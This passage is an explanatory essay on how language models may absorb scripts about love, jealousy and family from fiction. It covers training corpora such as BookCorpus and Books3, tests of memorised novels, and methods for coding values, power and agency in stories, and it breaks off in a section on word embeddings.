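# What language models learn from fiction about love, family and morality

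## Values, social scripts and how a model can learn them from stories

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of text, or corpus. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) traces the presence of novels in such collections back to the first GPT model, which OpenAI published in 2018. Fiction is full of courtships, marriages, quarrels between parents and children, and endings in which people get what they deserve. Literary scholars and computer scientists have therefore begun to ask which of these patterns a model learns, and whether they appear in the stories it writes and the advice it gives.

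An invented scene helps to define the terms. Martin sees Ruth laughing with a man outside the station. He follows them, shouts at her in the street, and learns that the man is her brother. She does not answer Martin's calls for three days. On the fourth evening he comes to her door and apologises. She says, "You were only afraid of losing me," and lets him in.

A *value* is a general priority, such as loyalty or independence, that guides judgement across many situations. If Ruth takes Martin back because she puts loyalty above her independence, the same priority should also affect how she responds when a friend lets her down or an employer offers her a job abroad. A *norm* is a shared expectation about what people should or should not do in a given situation. The scene contains at least two conflicting norms, that people should not follow a partner through the streets and that they should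 accept an honest apology. A *social script* is an expected sequence of events and roles in a familiar situation. Here the sequence is suspicion, accusation, discovery of the mistake, apology and pardon, and the roles are a jealous lover, an innocent partner and a supposed rival. A *stereotype* is a trait or role that people attribute to others because of the group they belong to, for instance that men are possessive and women forgive.

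Values, scripts and stereotypes overlap in an actual story, but they can be distinguished by asking what change would remove each one. Swapping the names, so that Ruth follows Martin, keeps the script intact but removes the stereotype, or replaces it with a different one about hysterical women. Putting the apology before the shouting breaks the script without changing anyone's values. A single script can also contain norms and stereotypes. *Sex on the Screen*, a content analysis of free internet pornography, describes traditional sexual scripts as monogamous, heteronormative (treating couples of one man and one woman as the normal or only case) and gendered, with the man assertive and the woman desirable.

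Nothing so far settles whether the author approves of Martin. *Depiction* means showing a behaviour in a story, and *endorsement* means presenting it as good or recommending it. The passage depicts a man following his girlfriend. Ruth's line at the door suggests endorsement, because it treats the pursuit as proof of love and then rewards it. But if Martin breaks her arm two hundred pages later, the same passage becomes a warning that she missed. Roland and So use the literary theorist James Phelan's account of how readers tell the difference. A reader follows the characters as if they were people acting for their own ends, but stays aware that someone invented them for a purpose, and so asks what that purpose is. The answer often depends on parts of the book far from the scene itself, which makes endorsement much harder to detect than depiction, both for scholars who code novels and for any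 program that works passage by passage.

In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) proposed that machines might learn social values from a culture's collected fiction, and suggested treating characters' actions as demonstrations of appropriate behaviour. This works for a protagonist who orders dinner in a restaurant, but it works for Martin only if the learner can also tell that the shouting was wrong. Riedl noted that stories rarely make their values explicit, and he expected that a computer would need human-level comprehension to extract them.

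### Where the script idea comes from

The computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson wanted programs to understand ordinary stories. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), they introduced the script, a way to represent knowledge about mundane situations, and SAM, a program that used scripts to understand stories. Their book *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977) sets out the theory at length.

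Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* defines a script as a causal chain that describes "the normal sequence of things in a familiar situation". The standard example is a visit to a restaurant, where the customer enters, orders, eats and leaves, and each step makes the next one possible. Some steps may vary, such as ordering from a waiter or at a cafeteria counter, but every version includes the steps that define the situation, in this case eating and paying. Each script takes the point of view of one role, so Ruth's script, in which a man follows her and makes a scene, differs from Martin's. A script also lets a writer mention things without introducing them. After "John went into the restaurant", a writer can refer to "the waitress" and readers will understand who she is. Similarly, once the brother's identity comes out, an author can write that the apology took Martin three days without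 having mentioned an apology before.

Schank supposed that scripts form through repetition, so that when a sequence has happened often enough, a word or a circumstance calls up the rest. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, tested such claims on Stanford students. When they asked 33 students to list what people do in a restaurant, the students listed 730 actions in all, and only four of these were mentioned by just one student. In their memory experiments, readers tended to confuse steps that a text had stated with steps that the script only implied. Readers of a scrambled text tended to recall the steps in their usual order. So a script is an expectation strong enough to fill gaps in a reader's memory of a text and put its steps back in their usual order. Bower and colleagues allowed that people acquire scripts from vicarious as well as direct experience, so someone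 who has never made a jealous scene may have learned from novels how one goes.

The sociologists John Gagnon and William Simon had reached the idea earlier by a different route. *The social dimension of sexuality*, from the Latin American research centre CLAM, reports that they worked on it at the Kinsey Institute in the late 1960s and first published it in their book *Sexual Conduct* (1973). They wanted to explain sexual behaviour while relying less on nature and biology. In *Sexual Scripts*, Simon and Gagnon (1986) set out three levels of script. Cultural scenarios are a society's shared instructions for playing a role, such as the idea that jealousy proves love. Interpersonal scripts are how particular people adapt those instructions to their situation, such as Ruth's, with her brother standing there and a train to catch. Intrapsychic, or individual, scripts are the wishes and rehearsals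 in one person's head, including whatever Martin pictured as he walked behind them.

Simon and Gagnon stress that cultural scenarios rarely predict behaviour fully, because the scenarios are too general to fit every case and people improvise. Finding the forgiven lover in ten thousand novels therefore identifies a cultural scenario but reveals little about what couples do. Wiederman (2015), in *Sexual Script Theory*, adds that researchers often use the theory as "a convenient metaphor" and that key criticisms of it still need answers. The same caution applies to language models, where "script" describes a regularity in text and implies nothing about what happens inside the model.

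### From word prediction to expectation

A language model predicts words, and the oldest way to do this is counting. Roland and So use "Call me Ishmael" as an example. To judge how likely the phrase is, one counts how often "me" follows "Call" in a body of text, and then how often "Ishmael" follows "me". This method fails for most longer sequences because they never occurred in the text. A neural network instead uses a large set of adjustable numbers to estimate probabilities, even for sequences that were not in its training text, and it can take many earlier words into account.

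Training then goes roughly as follows. The program takes a stretch of the corpus, say Martin's apology up to "She looked at him for a long time and then". It gives a probability to every word that might come next. It compares these estimates with the word that the author actually wrote, and shifts its numbers a little so that this word would have come out as more probable. Then it does the same with the next stretch. The usual measure of progress is *cross-entropy loss*, the model's average surprise at the actual words of a text:

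$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the word at position $t$ and $N$ is the number of words. A word adds 1 bit of surprise if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if the probability was one in a thousand. A lower score means the model predicted the words better.

No single sentence matters much in this process. But suppose the corpus contains a few thousand apologies after jealous scenes. The names differ and the phrases rarely recur, but in most of these scenes the injured party relents. A model whose internal numbers reflect the current point in the plot will predict the next words better than one whose numbers do not, because words about doors opening and voices softening are more likely there. Training that rewards only better predictions of words can therefore produce something that works like Schank's expectations,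 without anyone writing a rule about jealous lovers.

All of this is *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict missing or following words in a corpus. (BERT, which Roland and So studied with and without novels in its training data, guesses a hidden word from the words on both sides.) The result is a *base model*, which continues texts. Given a question about a jealous boyfriend, it may continue with an answer, more questions, or the first page of a short story.

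*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, or *chat model*. Developers train it on example conversations, then on preference or reward signals. People or other programs judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the better kind more likely. Some developers also use model-written stories to teach values. Post-training therefore changes how readily a model produces the forgiven lovers it learned from pretraining. In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, Elkins (2026) suggests that safety training and preference signals may discourage conflict and transgression in chat models' stories. She calls this a hypothesis because the early and recent experiments she compares also differ in model, data, prompts and settings.

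### Four claims about one pattern

Someone who says that "AI has learned from novels that jealousy is love" could mean any of four things:

1. The pattern is in the corpus. Many stories in the training data contain a jealous lover whom the partner forgives.
2. The model can predict it. After reading the scene as far as the apology, the model gives forgiveness a higher probability than a closed door.
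3. The model produces it by default, a *default* being what a model depicts when the prompt leaves the matter open. A user asks for a love story and nothing more, and the forgiven lover turns up.
4. The model recommends it. A user writes that her boyfriend followed her to the station, and the model advises her to take him back.

Each claim needs its own evidence (a count, a probability, a sample of stories, a set of answers), and each can be true even if the next is false.

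Even if pardons in a corpus always depend on something much earlier in the book, such as a promise in chapter two, a model may fail to connect the two. Elkins reports results from NoCha, a 2024 test in which models judged claims about novels. Accuracy averaged 59.8 per cent when sentence-level evidence could settle the claim, and 41.6 per cent when settling it took reasoning across the whole book. Those models are now old, and the test measured how they read novels rather than what they learn in training, so it supports only the conclusion that long-range patterns are harder for models to use than local ones. Other text can also outweigh the pattern. If novelists forgive a partner like Martin but many more forum posts urge people like Ruth to leave, a model might expect Ruth to leave unless something marks the passage as romance.

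*What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?* (Sancheti and Rudinger, 2021) found that an early generation of models could predict parts of a script without being able to produce a whole one. Because fill-in-the-blank tests suit language models well, the researchers asked for complete scripts instead, such as the steps of baking a cake. In one attempt, GPT-2 listed serving the cake before putting it in the oven, and BART and T5 produced no events at all. Current models write such lists easily, but what a model can write still differs from what it usually writes. A chat model might finish Martin's story just as a romance novelist would if a user supplied the first half, yet still fill its own stories with couples who never raise their voices. Elkins cites a study of 11,800 stories that GPT-4o-mini wrote from a single prompt design. The stories tended to play down conflict and end in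 reconciliation.

A model that puts the pardon scene into every love story may still advise a worried user that following a partner is a warning sign. The two are consistent, just as a crime writer can disapprove of murder. A model could also recommend forgiveness without the other claims being true of it. It might do so because its corpus included sermons, or because post-training rewarded soothing answers, even if it had never been trained on a novel.

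Research on people also separates knowing a script, such as how a jealous scene goes, from acting on it. *Links of Perceived Pornography Realism with Sexual Aggression via Sexual Scripts*, a study of German university students, draws on a theory by Wright in which a person acquires a script, a situation activates it, and the person applies it only after judging it suitable.

### Fiction as a record of life

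Even a reliable count of forgiven lovers in a corpus is easy to misread, because fiction is a poor sample of life. Riedl gives the example of a news story about a bank robbery, which reports what made that robbery different and omits what all robberies share, because readers already know it. A program that learned from such stories would miss the most common facts. He argues that any story interesting enough to tell is in some sense an outlier. Computational linguists call the general problem reporting bias. Bower and colleagues encountered a version of it when they asked students to write a completely common, boring story about a lecture or a visit to the doctor. The students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures, so the researchers had to ask for a list of actions instead.

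Fiction about love and family is biased towards dramatic events. Novelists dwell on courtship, quarrels and turning points in a marriage, and skip the many evenings when one partner comes home late and the other hardly looks up. A model that tried to learn from novels how often jealousy follows lateness would instead learn how often authors find it worth writing about. Such scenes may even suggest that jealousy is unusual. Riedl notes that a story about an unexpected event lets one infer that the opposite is normal, so if Martin's pursuit is worth a chapter, most people do not behave like that. Readers draw this inference easily because they have experience outside books, but whether a given model does so needs to be tested.

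Romance also has a bias toward love that begins in hostility. Elkins cites Janice Radway's study of romance readers, whose ideal story starts with a distant or hostile hero and gradually reveals his capacity for deep feeling. Elizabeth and Darcy in *Pride and Prejudice* likewise begin by disliking each other. Early hostility is a fairly good sign of later love within the genre, but that would be a bad rule for Ruth.

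Elkins, a literary scholar at Kenyon College, asks why developers accepted cost and legal risk to obtain modern books, including fiction, when their models still write poor long fiction. She proposes that fiction may concentrate patterns of thought and behaviour that are sparse in other large bodies of text. A police report on the incident at the station would give the time, the names and the shouting, but a novelist can also trace how what Martin felt when he saw the laugh led him to follow, what the shouting did to Ruth, and what her silence then did to him. Riedl had made a similar point, that stories can spell out thought processes an observer could not see.

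Elkins gives particular weight to characters' errors. Characters misread one another and revise their beliefs step by step, while nonfiction often gives only the conclusion. A novel can also follow several people who each know part of the truth. For example, Martin does not know about the brother, and Ruth does not know how long Martin stood watching. In dialogue, people say less than they mean, and an author can show what they think alongside what they say.

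Elkins presents this argument as a proposal and a hunch. She does not measure how densely novels contain such patterns compared with letters or court transcripts, or test whether a model gains from them. She grants that diplomatic correspondence has subtext too, and that ethnographers trace social complexity. She also concedes that the companies' actions are weak support, because the court records show that developers wanted books but not that they wanted fiction in particular. About two thirds of the titles in Books3, one of the collections at issue, are nonfiction. The length and quantity of books might equally explain why developers wanted them.

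Even if she is right, the motives and misunderstandings in novels have been through the same selection as the plots. Fictional misunderstandings tend to come to light before the last page, and the reader usually finds out what the characters really felt. Many real misunderstandings never come to light, so a model could learn a good deal from novels about how people misread each other and still expect far too many of those mistakes to be cleared up.

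## Finding out which fiction a model was trained on

Researchers need to know which books are in a model's training data before they can count the forgiven lovers in them. Some developers publish their training data or name the collections they used, so researchers can check. The companies behind the best-known chat models mostly keep their data secret, so the evidence for those models comes from court records and from tests of what text a model can reproduce.

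### Documented collections of books

When the training data is documented, the researcher lists the collections in the corpus and obtains the files, if possible in the version the developer used. The researcher then counts the duplicates, sorts the texts by genre, and totals the words in each genre. Nearly all of these steps are difficult with BookCorpus, an early and widely used collection.

Researchers in Toronto and at MIT assembled BookCorpus around 2014 to match scenes in films with passages in novels. They downloaded free books of more than 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site for self-published e-books. OpenAI later used the collection to train the first GPT, and Google used it to train BERT. For years, most people who trained models on it knew little more than its reported size of 11,038 books. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021)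 found only 7,185 different books in the files. Many books were in several genre folders, including six that appeared five times, and 98 files were empty.

Romance was the largest genre, with 2,880 files or 26.1 per cent of the total. Fantasy made up 13.6 per cent and science fiction 7.5 per cent, and a separate vampire folder held 600 files. In 2021, romance made up only 16.0 per cent of Smashwords as a whole.

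The figure of 26.1 per cent is romance's share of all the copies, including duplicates. Bandy and Vincent established that each file name stood for one book, and a folder cannot hold two files with the same name, so the romance folder must have held about 2,880 different books. That is 40 per cent of the 7,185 distinct books, though books labelled romance often carry another label as well.

Both percentages count files, so a novella of 25,000 words counts as much as a saga of 200,000, although the saga gives a model eight times as much text to train on. Among the free books on Smashwords in 2021, the most prolific tenth of authors had written 59 per cent of all the words. If a few of them like possessive heroes, the corpus could lean towards such heroes far more than a list of titles suggests. Bandy and Vincent mention one BookCorpus novel, *The Cop and the Girl from the Coffee Shop*, that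 is tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on Smashwords, but genre labels don't show how many others resemble it.

In 2016 the press reported on Google's use of these novels, including romances, to improve the language of its software. Richard Lea of *The Guardian* interviewed some of the novelists, and one told him "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book". BookCorpus is now mainly of historical interest. It contains just under a billion words, while developers today train on trillions.

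It was followed by Books3, which was larger and more notorious. According to *The Battle Over Books3 Could Change AI Forever*, the programmer Shawn Presser made it in a week by converting about 196,000 books from a pirate library called Bibliotik into plain text. Meta trained its LLaMA models on it. Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* obtained the collection and, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, counted more than 170,000 books, most of them published in the past 20 years. About a third of the titles are fiction, including books by Stephen King, Zadie Smith and Junot Díaz, though fiction's share of the text may differ. The title of Reisner's follow-up, preserved in beSpacific's *These 183,000 Books Are Fueling the Biggest Fight in Publishing and Tech*, gives a higher number. The counts probably differ because some files are hard to match to a known title.

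### Stories on the open web

Most training text now comes from web pages, where novels aren't labelled as novels. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) had a large language model sort sample pages into 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial or personal blog, and trained a small program to imitate its decisions. They then used the small program to classify 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of cleaned web text.

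"Creative Writing" made up 1.9 per cent of the tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens of web text would include 19 billion tokens of creative writing, more than ten times the length of BookCorpus.

The share of creative writing depends heavily on the quality filter that developers usually apply to web text. Wettig and colleagues compared two of these filters. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps educational pages, reduced the share to 1.3 per cent. DCLM-fasttext, which keeps pages resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, raised it to 5.4 per cent. Two developers who start from the same pages can therefore end up with a fourfold difference in fiction. Pages about family, friends and relationships made up 4.8 per cent of the unfiltered text, 1.3 per cent after FineWeb-Edu and 4.4 per cent after DCLM-fasttext. A model trained on the educational selection gets fewer love stories,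 but also less of the ordinary talk about relationships that might correct what it learns from them.

These are the best current figures for open web text. The category includes poems and song lyrics as well as short stories and chapters of novels, so prose fiction must be less than 1.9 per cent. Film transcripts belong to a different category, which also includes interviews, podcasts and court hearings and comes to 2.5 per cent in total. Wettig and colleagues give no separate figure for fan fiction, but a researcher with the corpus could estimate one by counting pages from the main fan-fiction sites. The 4.9 per cent for their topic "Literature" is the wrong figure for fiction, because the topic covers criticism, linguistics and philosophy and leaves out some fiction. An excerpt from a novel about a first date, for example, counts as "Social Life".

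The small program also makes mistakes. It agreed with the large model on 91.8 per cent of the pages where the large model was confident of the format. Personal blogs make up 22.9 per cent of the corpus, so mistaking one blog page in fifty for a story would alone add nearly half a percentage point to creative writing. The true share could easily be 1.5 or 2.5 per cent. The difference between the filters is large enough that it would remain even with errors of that size.

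### What lawsuits have brought out

Court cases sometimes reveal what developers have not disclosed about their training data. The fullest account so far comes from a copyright suit that a group of authors brought against Anthropic, the company that makes the chat model Claude. The court found that a co-founder downloaded 196,640 books from Books3 in early 2021, as Publishers Weekly reports in *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*. According to the *Order on Fair Use* of June 2025, he then downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen, and in 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Reisner, in *The Unbelievable Scale of AI’s Pirated-Books Problem* (2025), describes LibGen as many times larger than Books3, with recent novels by writers such as Sally Rooney and Percival Everett as well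 as a great deal of nonfiction.

The company also bought millions of printed books and scanned them. The June 2025 order described this, and documents unsealed in January 2026 added detail. *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) reproduces part of a *Washington Post* report on "Project Panama", which an internal planning document called "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world". *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) describes how machines sliced off the spines and scanners processed the pages. *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic’s Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026) says the purpose was to teach the company's model "how to write well". This comes slightly closer than earlier evidence to Elkins's suggestion that developers wanted fiction for what it could teach, though people can also learn to write well from essays.

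The number of copies a company acquired doesn't show how many different books there were, how many of them were novels, or which ones were used to train a particular model. But if a company has millions of books, a given well-known novel is probably among them, and it becomes more useful to ask how often its text occurs and how much weight it had in training.

### The name-cloze test

When a model's data are secret, one can still test whether the model knows a book's text. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, did this for ChatGPT and GPT-4 with what they call a *name cloze*, a fill-in-the-blank test on characters' names. Suppose that the story of Martin and Ruth is a published novel, and that it contains this passage:

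> By the time the kettle boiled she had read the letter twice. He was still standing in the hall with his hat in his hands, and neither of them mentioned the station. "Sit down," said ______, "you are letting the cold in."

The test runs as follows:

1. A program that recognises names goes through the whole novel and picks out passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contain one character's name and no other name of any kind. The passage above qualifies, with "Ruth" in the gap.
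2. The researcher draws 100 such passages at random and blanks out the names. Chang and colleagues left out books that had fewer than 100.
3. Each passage goes to the model with an instruction to supply the missing name in one word and to guess if unsure. The instruction includes two solved examples.
4. The novel's score is the share of the 100 names that the model gets right.

Nothing in the passage suggests Ruth rather than Anna or Margaret. One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and got every name wrong. Answering "Mary" each time would have scored 0.6 per cent. One correct "Ruth" might be luck, but thirty correct names out of a hundred would mean that the text appeared somewhere in the model's training data.

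Chang and colleagues tested 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. GPT-4 supplied 98 per cent of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76 per cent in the first *Harry Potter* book. The averages by category were far lower:

| Category | GPT-4, names correct | ChatGPT, names correct |
|---|---|---|
| Novels published before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
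| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Action and spy novels | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Romance | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pulitzer prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The love stories on which GPT-4 scored highest were mostly old ones. It scored 70 per cent on *Emma*, 62 per cent on *Pride and Prejudice* and 49 per cent on *Jane Eyre*. *Fifty Shades of Grey*, also at 49 per cent, was the notable exception among modern romances. It was also in BookCorpus, although the makers of that collection had described its authors as unpublished. Even BERT guessed 13 per cent of the names in the novel, while scoring close to zero on almost everything else.

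These models are now several generations old, but newer ones also recall famous books better than obscure ones. *OWL* (2025), a study of what models recall of world literature in several languages, found high scores for titles like *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* and almost none for less prominent works.

### Measuring memorised text directly

The name cloze needs only a model's answers, so it suited ChatGPT and GPT-4, for which OpenAI did not provide word probabilities. With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers learned in training, a researcher can compute the probability the model assigns to the exact words of a book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did this for 14 models and 200 books from Books3 in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025).

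They took 100 tokens of a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Then they moved forward ten characters and repeated the process until the end of the book. They counted a stretch as memorised if $p$ was at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because $p$ is the product of fifty probabilities. To reach it, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 87 per cent on average, which is a cross-entropy loss of only 0.2 bits per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one memorised stretch.

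Coverage was close to zero for most books and most models, and the exceptions were mainly famous books and large models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was about 96 per cent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49 per cent for *The Alchemist*. From the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", the model reproduced nearly the whole *Harry Potter* volume. These cases don't show up in averages, since the same model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent across random passages from Books3.

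A model can score low on a book it was trained on. Meta trained Llama on Books3, which includes Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, yet the novel's coverage stayed below 0.4 per cent for every model at the thresholds Cooper and colleagues report. Pythia 12B, also trained on Books3, gave a probability of at least 1 per cent to stretches covering only 0.4 per cent of *Harry Potter*. So we cannot tell from GPT-4's score of 2.9 per cent for romance how many romances OpenAI trained it on.

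A high score can also mislead, because a model can learn passages from a book that its developer never had. Chang and colleagues searched the web for ten-word strings from each novel. Among books published before 1928, those with more Google results tended to get higher scores from GPT-4, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean an identical order). Among later books, the correlation was 0.37. Some of the online copies of in-copyright books were full texts, but many were quotations in Goodreads reviews, study guides and flashcards for students. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity raises both the number of results and the score, since a popular novel is quoted more, pirated more and included in more training collections.

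Cooper and colleagues could distinguish more clearly between a model that had seen quotations from a book and one trained on the full text, because they had a model for comparison. Microsoft trained Phi 4 without whole in-copyright books, yet it had memorised text in four small parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Coates quotes both, and so do thousands of web pages. Similarly, the seven largest models all memorised the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain much-quoted lines. A model that has memorised only a book's famous lines may have learned them from a page of quotations, whereas long runs of memorised, unremarkable narration make it much more likely that the full text was in the training data. Even then, the copy may have come from somewhere other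 than the collection under suspicion.

### Memorised books and influential books

The tests described here do not show that the most memorised novels are the ones that shaped a model's ideas about love. A model memorises a text largely because the same words recur many times in its training data. But it can learn the script of the forgiven lover from thousands of novels that share hardly any phrases. Together, those novels might have done more to teach the model that script than *Pride and Prejudice* did, even if each of them scored zero on every test.

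Some evidence suggests that memorised books affect what a model writes elsewhere. When ChatGPT and GPT-4 got a name wrong, they gave names typical of the books they had memorised best several times as often as names typical of the books they had memorised least. Chang and colleagues conclude that information from memorised books "bleeds out into other narrative contexts". But the evidence covers only names, and they describe any claim about the values in those books as speculative. Testing such a claim requires other methods, such as comparing models trained with and without BookCorpus or tracing a particular output back to the texts behind it.

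Memorisation does matter when testing what a model expects of a couple. When GPT-4 was asked to date 250-word passages, it was off by an average of 0.6 years for the books it had memorised best and 14.5 years for those it had memorised least, probably because it recognised the famous ones and recalled their dates. If a researcher gives a model the scene before Darcy's second proposal and asks what happens next, it may likewise answer "she accepts" from memory. A novel with a name-cloze score near zero makes a better test, and one published after the model's training ended is better still. Cooper and colleagues checked their own method this way, using Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life* (2025). The Llama models could reproduce only the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

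## Measuring how love, family and morality are portrayed in a body of fiction

With the files of a collection such as BookCorpus, a researcher can start counting how often a lover is forgiven. One person could do this by hand for ten novels. For ten thousand, someone has to turn a judgement about a scene into an instruction that a program or a team of annotators can repeat, and much of the meaning can be lost in doing so.

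### From novels to counts

To measure how often fiction rewards a jealous pursuit like Martin's, a researcher must first choose a corpus, and that choice limits every later claim. Bestsellers can be used to study what people bought, and a random sample from a self-publishing site to study what people wrote. Many studies use Project Gutenberg, a free online library, because its books are out of copyright, but this also means the books are old. To study what a model could have learned, the best corpus is a sample of the fiction in its training data, weighted by length. Word counts also miss what illustrations add to a book. Gong, Lin and colleagues, in *Gender and Power in Japanese Light Novels*, study a popular form that combines prose with anime-style illustrations.

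The researcher then defines the categories. Pursuit, for example, might be defined as "one character follows, watches or waits for another who has not agreed to it". The researcher can instead derive categories from the text. In *Exploring the 'language of intimacy' in English and French romance novels*, Novakova, Kraif and Gymnich (2025) searched for grammatical constructions that recur significantly often and used them to describe the genre's typical language and the differences in style between English and French.

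Even an obvious category such as gender may not fit the corpus. In the Omegaverse, a setting shared by many writers of fan fiction, characters have a second gender (Alpha, Beta or Omega), and many couples are two men. Comparing "he" with "she" can't show which of two men dominates. Yang and Pianzola measured the difference in power between partners in English-language stories from eight fandoms in *Exploring the Evolution of Gender Power Difference through the Omegaverse Trope*.

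After that, a program has to find the characters. It must recognise names and work out that "Martin", "he" and "her fiancé" are the same person, which is called coreference resolution. Programs get worse at this as texts get longer, and in a whole novel they tend to merge several characters into one. *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction* (Neugarten, 2025) therefore left out every story of 10,000 words or more, and most novels are several times that length.

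The coder can now record who did what to whom, and what each person gained or lost by it. Martin shouts and is met with three days of silence, then apologizes and is let back in. A coder who stops at the end of the chapter will record that the pursuit was rewarded, even if the rest of the book condemns it. The instructions therefore have to specify when coders judge the outcome, which for moral reward should usually be at the end of the book.

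Finally, at least two people should code the same sample without consulting each other. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others, so researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If 90 per cent of the apology scenes in a sample end in pardon, two coders who each chose "pardon" at random 90 per cent of the time would disagree on 18 per cent of the scenes. If the real coders disagree on 9 per cent, alpha is only 0.5, even though they agree on 91 per cent.

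A low alpha can result from vague instructions, careless coders or real differences between readers. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020), which had people judge verbs in English, Spanish and Russian news sentences, suggests that very high agreement would be a sign that the task was too simple. If half the coders find Ruth's pardon romantic and the other half find it ominous, averaging their answers would hide an interesting disagreement about the scene.

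### Word lists for moral concerns

The simplest automated tool is a list of words sorted by moral concern. The Moral Foundations Dictionary, a widely used example, has lists for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each divided into virtue words and vice words. A program counts the matches in a text and divides the count by the text's length.

In the sentence "He swore to protect his family and never to betray them", the program counts "protect" towards care and "family" towards loyalty. It also counts "betray" towards disloyalty, because it ignores "never". The original dictionary lists "mother" and "father" under authority, so a novel about an affectionate, disorganised mother would score highly on authority.

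Researchers can measure how similar a word's usual contexts are to those of the words on a moral list, instead of counting exact matches. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020), a study of news text, measured association with moral disgust this way, on a scale from 0 (closest) to 1 (weakest). The method also catches disgust that a writer expresses in words outside the list, but it doesn't distinguish a narrator who finds a character disgusting from one who reports that the neighbours do.

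Word lists are a reasonable way to test whether family sagas mention loyalty more often than spy novels do. They measure which moral concerns come up, but give little indication of whose side the author is on.

### Power and agency in verbs

A program needs grammar as well as vocabulary to find out who acts on whom. Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017), in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, built two lists of verbs for this purpose. The power list records whether a verb places the person acting above the person acted upon, as "dominates" does, or below them, as "honours" does. The agency list records whether a verb suggests that the person acting is decisive and able to move their story forward.

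The sentences "Martin needs Ruth. She waits for him." show how the scoring works. The program finds the verbs, identifies who acts in each sentence, and links "she" to Ruth. "Need" places the person who needs below the person needed, so Martin gets −1 for power and Ruth gets +1. "Wait" is a low-agency verb, so Ruth gets −1 for agency, even though she has more power than Martin. The program repeats this for every verb on its list and adds up each character's points. *Riveter* (Antoniak, Field and colleagues, 2023) made the whole procedure available as a ready-made tool.

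The scores are based on fairly unreliable judgements. Three paid online workers rated each verb, with letters in place of names ("X rescued Y") to avoid suggesting a gender. Agreement between workers, measured by alpha, was 0.34 for 1,700 power verbs and 0.27 for 2,000 agency verbs. Pairs of workers chose the same label only 56 and 51 per cent of the time. But they seldom chose opposite labels, so agreement rises to 96 and 94 per cent if a middle rating counts as agreeing with either extreme. One verb's score therefore means little, but a sum over thousands of verbs can be informative if the errors are not all in the same direction.

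Sap and colleagues applied the lists to 772 film scripts with about 21,000 characters, 34.6 per cent of them women. They then estimated how well the verbs attached to a character predict the character's gender, allowing for how much text each character has. A character one standard deviation above the average on high-agency verbs had 61 per cent lower odds of being a woman (coefficient −0.951). For verbs that give the person acting more power, the odds were 37 per cent lower. In dialogue, men used more commands and women used more hedges.

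These scores measure characters' power and agency, not whether women are present in a story. A film passes the Bechdel test if two named women talk to each other about something other than a man. Disney's *Cinderella* passes, but when Sap and colleagues scored its plot summary, Cinderella had much less power and agency than Elsa in *Frozen*.

Power and agency can also differ for the same person. In "She amuses him", an example from *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019), the verb gives her high agency but gives him more power. A fixed list of scores leaves out many verbs and ignores context, so the researchers trained a program to estimate scores for verbs in whole sentences.

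Grammar also causes errors. In the news study of dehumanization, the program gave homosexual people high agency because "homosexual" appeared in the subject of "violate", even though the word described relationships, not people. A sentence in a novel such as "Ruth's silence tormented him" could cause the same error.

### Word embeddings and the Cinderella complex

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, calculated so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. These numbers can be treated as coordinates in space, where "bride" is nearer to "wedding" than to "invoice". A researcher can then draw a line from sad words to happy words and measure how far along it any other word falls.

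Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *The Cinderella Complex*, drew such a line with embeddings computed from Google News. They averaged the vectors of eight words such as "joy" and "luck", subtracted the average of seven words such as "sorrow" and "fail", and scored each word $w$ by the angle between its vector and the result:

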